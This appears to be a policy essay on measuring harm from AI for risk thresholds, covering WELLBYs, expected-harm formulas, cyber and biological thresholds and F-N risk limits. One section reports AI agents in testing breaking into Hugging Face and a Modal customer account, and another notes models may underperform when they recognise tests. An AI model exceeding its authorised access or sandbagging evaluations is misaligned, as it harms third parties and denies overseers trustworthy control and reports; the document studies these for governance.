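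The table scores both attacks using the earlier assumptions that Outage lowers the life satisfaction of 330 million people by a hundredth of a point for a year and leaves 10 million people without safe water for a month.

| Measure | Outage | Registry attack | Which is worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 0 | 0 | Neither |
| Total fall in life satisfaction at its worst, in points | 3.3 million | 1 million | Outage |
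| WELLBYs lost | 3.3 million | 20 million | Registry attack |
| People below the minimum | 10 million | 1 million | Outage |
| Person-years below the minimum | 830,000 | 20 million | Registry attack |

Counting duration reverses the ranking of the two scenarios on both welfare and human capability. The registry attack becomes worse than Outage after 10 months on the capability measure and after a little over three years on the welfare measure. Even if Outage caused a loss of nearly 10 million WELLBYs, as it does at the British government's price, the registry attack would cause a greater loss within 10 years.

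The death count stays tied at zero however long the harm lasts. Duration can still change how two events rank when both kill people. A heatwave that killed 30,000 frail people, each with a year left to live, would be worse than Outbreak by number of deaths, but Outbreak would be far worse by years of life lost (800,000 against 30,000).

A definition could instead require harm to be permanent, as many definitions of existential catastrophe do. This seems a mistake for lesser catastrophes. It would exclude the registry attack because people got their homes back after 20 years. Multiplying the harm by its duration gives longer-lasting losses more weight without excluding those that eventually end.

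An official who has to act early can use the expected duration. If a loss has a 90 per cent chance of lasting 1 year and a 10 per cent chance of lasting 50, its expected duration is (0.9 × 1) + (0.1 × 50), or 5.9 years. Most of the 5.9 years comes from the less likely outcome, so a small error in its probability changes the estimate a good deal.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is a useful test because it alarmed many people but did little measurable damage. According to a Washington Post report relayed by natoaktual.cz, a Czech news site, the agents gained access to some internal datasets and login credentials, and it was unclear at the time whether customers' data was affected. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Accessed Cloud Platform Before Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that they also got into a customer's account at another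 company, Modal. According to KQED, Hugging Face stopped the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to OpenAI's testing.

Early reports gave no figure for the losses. According to *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026), Hugging Face asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power, which OpenAI had not agreed to provide by 27 July. The table uses this demand as a generous upper figure for the losses, although it is not an estimate of damage.

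| Definition | Does the intrusion qualify? |
|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | No. 100 million dollars is a tenth of the limit |
| New York and Illinois laws | No. The limits are the same, and neither law takes effect until 2027 |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | No, for the same reason as SB 53 |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | No. 100 million dollars is a two-thousandth of 200 billion |
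| EU, "serious incident" | Possibly, if the agents obtained personal data |

The EU's definition might apply because EU law treats the protection of personal data as a fundamental right. It is less clear that the reporting rules cover an internal test of an unreleased model.

The case also shows why the definition of "incident" matters, because the agents entered accounts at two companies. If each company had lost 600 million dollars, the total would have passed California's limit only if the two intrusions counted as one incident.

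Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, says it was a mistake that the law didn't cover the hack (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The gap was partly deliberate. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes that late amendments limited some kinds of critical safety incident to those that actually cause harm. OpenAI now wants the law to require developers to monitor models in training or testing for conduct that could get past another company's security and expose its confidential information (Engadget, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). That duty would depend on what a model does, whether or not anyone can show a loss.

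A harm metric should give the intrusion a low score, because the known harm was small. Raising the score to reflect what might have happened would mix severity with probability, so later readers couldn't tell a near miss from a disaster. But a low score is a poor reason to exempt the intrusion from reporting.

The nuclear industry deals with this by grading failed safeguards separately from harm to people. Its international scale runs from 1 to 7, and failed safeguards alone can put an event as high as level 3, even if no radiation escapes and nobody is hurt. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten most of the way through the lid of the reactor vessel. Nothing had leaked to harm the public, but American regulators still rated the event a 3. A similar scale for AI could record the Hugging Face intrusion as a serious failure of control without calling it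 a catastrophe.

### Evidence that would help

The case for including slow harm would be much stronger if researchers could show how much of it AI had caused. The Pennsylvania study links job loss to early death, but nobody has an equally good way to link AI to job loss across a whole economy. Governments could record when each large employer adopts AI and for which tasks, so researchers could compare early adopters with late ones. New York already asks employers who file notice of mass layoffs whether automation was a reason, but employers may be reluctant to say yes, so payroll records would be better evidence.

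To settle how much duration should matter in practice, we need records of how people recover, as well as systems. *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (1993), by Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan, tracked workers who lost their jobs in Pennsylvania in the 1980s. It found long-term losses averaging about 25 per cent of earnings a year, even among those who found new jobs. Employment figures alone would have shown the workers with new jobs as recovered. After a real Outage, investigators would similarly need to check whether the businesses and patients who depended on the damaged systems had recovered, as well as whether engineers had restored the systems.

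## Which measures can a risk threshold use?

Records of how people recover from a disaster come too late to help a developer decide whether to release a model. A harm metric can affect that decision only if it is part of a rule that engineers can apply before release.

### From harm to a test

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes how to build such a rule. A company or regulator first sets a risk threshold, for example that a new AI system must not raise the chance of a cyberattack costing X dollars by more than Y percentage points. Analysts then trace how the system could lead to that harm and work out which model capabilities would push the risk past the threshold. Engineers test the system for those capabilities before release, and the company adds safeguards if it has them.

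Other industries usually compare an estimate of risk directly with the limit. Under American aviation rules, a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing may happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. Britain's nuclear regulator considers a plant's risk unacceptable if it gives a member of the public more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying in a year.

Koessler and colleagues think estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to be the only basis for a decision. They want companies to use the estimates to help set thresholds for model capabilities, and then to rely mainly on those thresholds. The computing power used in training is easier to measure but a much poorer guide to risk, so they would use it only to identify models that need closer examination.

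Starting from harm lets a company measure different dangers in the same unit. If it sets thresholds for hacking and persuasion without estimating the harm from either, it may unknowingly accept a hundred times more risk from one than from the other. Few companies have properly defined how much risk they would accept. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, all 12 companies scored below 25 per cent on this.

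### The formula for expected harm

Expected harm is the average of all possible harms, weighted by their probabilities. For each kind of attack, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, calculate it as:

Expected harm per year = N × P × h

N is the number of attempts a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the harm from each success. To find the harm that AI adds, they subtract the baseline and add up the results for every kind of attack:

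Extra expected harm = sum of [(N × P × h with AI) − (N × P × h without AI)]

Suppose 10 groups a year try to release a pathogen as deadly as the one in Outbreak, and a new model raises each group's chance of success from 0.0005 to 0.001. The extra expected harm is:

(10 × 0.001 × 20,000) − (10 × 0.0005 × 20,000) = 100 deaths a year

No actual year would have 100 deaths. The model turns a disaster expected once in 200 years into one expected once in 100.

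If each death takes away 40 years of life at 6 points a year, the extra harm is 24,000 WELLBYs. The extra harm is 4,000 person-years if we instead measure the time people spend below a minimum level of human capability. Only h changes with the measure, so people who disagree about what makes a disaster bad can use the same forecasts of how many attacks there will be and how many will succeed.

The choice of baseline can determine whether a model stays within a limit on extra harm. If the baseline includes a rival's model that has already raised the chance of success to 0.001, an equally capable second model adds nothing to that chance, and its developer could release it under any such limit. Koessler and colleagues don't settle whether the baseline should include competitors' systems. They warn that if it includes systems competitors are expected to release, each company might behave recklessly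 because it expects the others to.

The formula suits attacks better than slow harm, because Slump has no attempts or successes to count. An analyst could instead multiply the probability of Slump by its loss of 250 million WELLBYs. A model that raised that probability by 1 in 10,000 would do about as much expected harm as the model in the pathogen example, but no economist could estimate one model's effect on the labour market that precisely.

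### A number for cyberattacks

Anterola and colleagues begin with an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about 500 billion dollars a year, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 100 billion to 1 trillion. They divide this among ten kinds of attack. For phishing, in which criminals trick people into giving away their passwords, they assume 80 million attempts a year, a 10 per cent success rate and a loss of 10,000 dollars per success, which comes to 80 billion dollars a year.

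They then suppose that anyone can use a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. In this scenario, phishing attempts rise by a fifth, and 12 per cent of the new attempts succeed, which adds 19.2 billion dollars in harm. Across all ten kinds of attack, the extra harm is 67.9 billion dollars a year.

This figure illustrates the method and is not a forecast. Anterola and colleagues chose most of the inputs themselves and adjusted the ten baseline figures to add up to 500 billion. They leave out any benefit from AI that helps defenders, and they assume that existing attempts are no more likely to succeed than before. If 12 per cent of existing attempts also succeeded, the extra harm from phishing would be 35.2 billion dollars instead of 19.2 billion.

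Nearly three-quarters of the total comes from phishing and other common crimes that need little skill. The paper compares the total with SB 53's $1 billion limit, but that limit applies to a single incident, and most of these crimes are far too small to reach it. The paper acknowledges this mismatch, which means that a year of ordinary fraud could exceed its reference level without any event that qualifies as a catastrophe under SB 53.

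The estimate also depends on who can use the model. It falls to 0.32 billion dollars if access is limited to vetted customers. Safeguards would have to cut exposure to about 1.5 per cent of its level under public access to keep the extra harm below 1 billion dollars, and nobody has shown that existing safeguards achieve this.

Anterola and colleagues propose a threshold based on what a model can do instead of the dollar figure. A model would need stronger safeguards once it could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, using up to 100 million tokens (the small units of text that models process). Earlier models in their comparison had never completed it. In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 out of 10 runs and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in 6 out of 10. GPT-5.5 crossed a cyber threshold in OpenAI's policy, and the company added safeguards, but Anthropic's policy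 had no cyber threshold.

The proposed test requires the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero, to prevent one lucky run from deciding the result. But with the chosen type of interval, the lower end is above zero after any single success, so one run still decides it. Ten failures are also weak evidence of safety, since a model that completes the attack in a quarter of runs would still fail all ten about 6 per cent of the time. Requiring a minimum success rate above zero would fix the first problem, and more runs would help with the second.

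Measuring the harm in WELLBYs would leave this test unchanged, but it could change a company's priorities. At the US Department of Transportation's rate, a loss of 67.9 billion dollars is as bad as nearly 5,000 deaths a year, or 50 times the harm in the pathogen example. At the British price of a WELLBY, the loss is almost 140 times the harm in that example.

### Why there is no number for biology

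A biological attack has to pass through several stages. Anterola and colleagues list six: planning, acquiring a pathogen, enhancing it, preparing it for use, delivering it and evading detection. If p₁ is the chance of completing the first stage, and each later p is the chance of completing that stage after the ones before it, then:

P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅ × p₆

AI has mostly helped with the stages that depend on information, while the physical stages remain difficult. Suppose a group has a 50 per cent chance of planning an attack well and a 1 in 1,000 chance of completing everything else. Even perfect advice on planning would only raise its overall chance of success from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 1,000. But automated laboratories and AI tools for designing proteins may in time make the physical stages easier. An attacker may also have several ways to complete a stage, so an estimate based on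 one route would understate the chance of success.

Researchers can check their estimates for cyberattacks against breach reports and simulated networks, but they can't do this for biological attacks. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that N is effectively zero in the historical record, nobody has observed a success rate for the whole sequence, and the number of deaths is hypothetical.

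Tests of AI models don't fill the gap. On one set of difficult virology questions, the best models score about 52 per cent and experts about 22 per cent, but answering questions doesn't demonstrate the ability to carry out an attack. A 2024 trial by RAND, a research organisation, found that access to the models of the time didn't significantly change how viable attack plans were. In Anthropic's trials, people with Claude Opus 4 wrote protocols that scored 1.82 times as high as those written without it. The ratio rose to 1.97 with Opus 4.5, but evaluators judged the next model slightly less helpful. These trials were small, and a model may underperform if it recognises that it is being tested.

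Anterola and colleagues therefore describe what a biological threshold might look like without claiming that anyone could apply it yet. It could require extra safeguards when experts' estimates imply that AI at least doubles the chance of a successful attack by making success at the physical stages more likely. This rule's weakness is that doubling a tiny risk may do little harm. Koessler and colleagues make the same point by noting that a 5 per cent rise in deaths from heart attacks is much worse than the same percentage rise in deaths from sharks. In the pathogen example, doubling the chance of success from 0.0005 adds 100 expected deaths a year, but doubling it from 0.000005 adds only one.

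The paper's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research doesn't measure harm. A model would cross it if progress, measured by an index of test scores, ran at least five times faster than the earlier trend for at least three months. For Mythos Preview, the figure was about 2.7 times the trend. This may be the most relevant of the three thresholds to Sidelining, because faster progress could make it harder for people to keep control. But people could also lose influence while AI improved at its usual speed.

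### Limits on how often many people die

Many regulators limit each person's risk of death from an activity to 1 in a million a year. The pathogen example would easily meet this limit, because 100 extra expected deaths spread over 8 billion people raise each person's yearly risk by 1 in 80 million. Regulators therefore often add a separate limit for accidents that kill many people at once.

They can draw this limit on an F-N diagram, where N is now a number of deaths and F is how often accidents kill at least that many people. The limit is:

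F ≤ C ÷ N^α

TU Delft's *Safety Standards* explains that regulators choose C, the highest acceptable frequency of accidents with at least one death, and α, which sets how quickly the limit tightens as the number of deaths rises. They can also add a cut-off. Høj's *F-N Criterion lines* shows that if α is 1, frequency multiplied by deaths is the same everywhere on the line. If α is greater than 1, the limit is catastrophe-averse, meaning that accidents with ten times as many deaths must be more than ten times as rare. This table shows the highest acceptable yearly frequencies if C is 1 in 100.

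| Deaths | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 100 or more | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| 20,000 or more | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 40 billion |

Existing risk limits vary widely. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which a British body accepted a 1 in a million yearly chance of 1,000 deaths from transporting dangerous substances. The Swiss environment office required the chance to be 100,000 times smaller for tunnels and fixed installations. AI regulators who wanted to copy a limit from another industry would therefore have to choose between very different ones.

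Evans and Verlander (1997) argue in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?* that such limits are inconsistent and can lead to unreasonable conclusions. In a hypothetical case, a limit could reject one factory and allow another that kills more people on average. With C at 1 in 100 and α at 1, a factory with a 1 in 50,000 yearly chance of killing 1,000 people, and no other risk, would fail with an expected toll of 0.02 deaths a year. A second factory that just meets the limit for 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 deaths would pass with an expected toll of 0.037 deaths a year.

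Evans and Verlander prefer to minimise expected disutility, meaning average harm, with harm measured in a way that can give large accidents extra weight. For example, if harm is proportional to the number of deaths raised to the power of 1.2, Outbreak is about seven times as bad as 20,000 separate deaths.

A limit for AI would also have to specify whose risks it covers. If every company gets its own limit, ten companies can together create ten times that much risk. American rocket regulators once set separate limits for debris, toxic gas and blast, then replaced them with a single limit about equal to their sum.

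### Whether one large disaster is worse than many small ones

Catastrophe aversion is a preference for spreading the same expected number of deaths over smaller accidents. *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) discusses an example from the economist Thomas Schelling that supports the opposite preference. A family of four must choose among four aircraft, one of which has an unknown defect. If they fly separately, one of them will die and three will grieve. If they fly together, there is a 1 in 4 chance that they all die and a 3 in 4 chance that nobody does. Each person's risk is the same either way, but Schelling thought they should fly together to avoid bereavement.

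Cass Sunstein compared 200 certain deaths with a one in a million chance of 200 million deaths, about two-thirds of the American population at the time. The expected number of deaths is the same, but he would give priority to the second risk because he thinks losing most of a country's people harms society far more than a million times as much as losing 200 people.

Most people in surveys don't share this aversion. In 13 of the 19 results that Rheinberger and Treich list, people favoured the riskier option with more deaths at once. They opposed it in 3, and the other 3 were mixed. Answers also depend on the wording. When researchers asked about a disease expected to kill 600 people, 78 per cent chose to gamble if the results were described as deaths, but 72 per cent chose the safe option if they were described as lives saved. The choices were hypothetical and most involved fewer than 1,000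 deaths, so the surveys are weak evidence of attitudes to the collapse of a country.

Catastrophe aversion can also conflict with fairness. Suppose ten people can either share a 1 in 10 chance of all dying together or choose one of them to die for certain. Catastrophe aversion favours the certain death, although sharing the risk seems fairer.

Sunstein's example is convincing because mass death would destroy hospitals, governments and perhaps the chance of recovery. A steeper limit is a reasonable but crude way to account for those losses when a measure counts only deaths. If the measure already includes them, a steeper limit would count them twice.

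### Four tests

A harm metric can work in a rule only if analysts can forecast the harm before release, officials can observe it afterwards, and auditors can check the result. The result should also be hard for companies to manipulate. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sets a useful standard for auditing: several evaluators with the same resources should reach the same verdict. This table compares the five approaches.

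| Measure | Forecast | Observe | Audit | Ways to game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths and damage | Fair for cyberattacks, poor for pathogens | Quick when the harm is direct | Easiest | Dispute the cause or split up an incident |
| Welfare | Similar for attacks, poor for slow harm | Through surveys, often months later | Possible if officials fix the assumptions | Choose a convenient neutral point |
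| Human capability | Fair for infrastructure failures, poor for slow harm | Housing is visible, lost options often aren't | Possible with a fixed list and minimums | Lower a minimum or drop an item |
| Lost control | Very poor | Early signs only | Experts may disagree widely | Claim that recovery is likely |
| Several scales | Depends on the scale | Depends on the scale | Difficult where levels are vague | Choose favourable weights |

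Measures that need more assumptions give a company more ways to adjust the result. In the pathogen example, moving the neutral point from 1 to 6.05 cuts the expected loss from 24,000 WELLBYs to 3,800. Estimates of whether people could recover lost control are even easier to adjust, because officials could hardly set the chance of a revolution in advance, as they could the neutral point.

Whichever measure a threshold uses, underestimating the probability of harm can make a model appear to fall below it. A company that wants to release a model has a reason to choose a probability of 0.0006 over 0.001 when the evidence would allow either. Koessler and colleagues suggest using outside assessors and asking different people to estimate different stages of an attack, so that nobody can easily steer the overall estimate.

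Deaths and damage do best overall on the tests, but the tests only assess how reliably a measure works. Even a perfectly reliable count of deaths would miss the harm in Sidelining, because no one dies in that scenario.

### What should trigger a duty

One proposal is to keep deaths and damage as the legal trigger and monitor other harms. Koessler and colleagues suggest starting with harms that are easy to measure, such as deaths, while developing measures for discrimination, disinformation and social disruption. They think limits on developers are especially justified when a single event could do great harm and no other company could be held accountable. One of their example rules covers only direct effects, so it would leave out workers who lose their jobs to AI.

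This is practical, but governments might collect the other figures and then do nothing. One of Koessler and colleagues' arguments for thresholds is that they make people act on estimates, and the same argument applies to monitoring. A government could decide in advance the levels at which it would help people, much like the automatic payments Claudia Sahm proposed for when unemployment rises.

A threshold can also join several triggers with "or", such as more than 50 deaths, a million people without housing or medical care for a year, or a permanent loss of political influence. This would cover Slump and Sidelining without an official having to convert votes into deaths, but it would also produce more false alarms. If each of five independent triggers has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm in a year, the chance of at least one is about 23 per cent. The limits also have to be roughly comparable,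 or the easiest to reach will set off most of the duties, as the money limit might in the survey of 272 experts.

False alarms matter less if a trigger leads to a milder duty. Many industries use two limits. A risk above the upper limit is unacceptable. A company has to make a risk between the two "as low as reasonably practicable", which usually means reducing it until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. A law on AI could bar the release of a model that made Outbreak too likely, but require only reasonable precautions against harms that are harder to forecast.

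The most radical proposal is to stop separating catastrophic harm from other harm. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that AI safety includes any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI, whether the harm comes from bias, privacy violations, economic damage, terrorism or uncontrolled AI systems. How the field is defined affects who gets funding, whose work researchers read and whom politicians consult. Harding and Kirk-Giannini would judge each research effort on its merits, and they expect this to prevent more harm than excluding some research from the start.

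This argument is convincing for research. If a million dollars could prevent either 100 deaths from faulty medical software or 80 from a pathogen, calling only the pathogen catastrophic is no reason to fund work on it first. Funders could drop the line between catastrophic and other harms and still treat some harms as worse than others. Someone who thinks extinction would destroy an enormous future could still spend most of the money on preventing it.

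Harding and Kirk-Giannini write about the scope of a field and its place in governance, not about when a legal duty should begin. A duty to report within 15 days needs a threshold, even if the harm just above it is nearly the same as the harm just below. Some laws could avoid a threshold by making developers pay more as expected harm rises. At 13.7 million dollars per expected death, the developer in the pathogen example would owe 1.37 billion dollars a year. It could halve that bill by persuading a court that the chance of success was 0.00075 instead of 0.001, and there might never be an attack to show which figure was closer.
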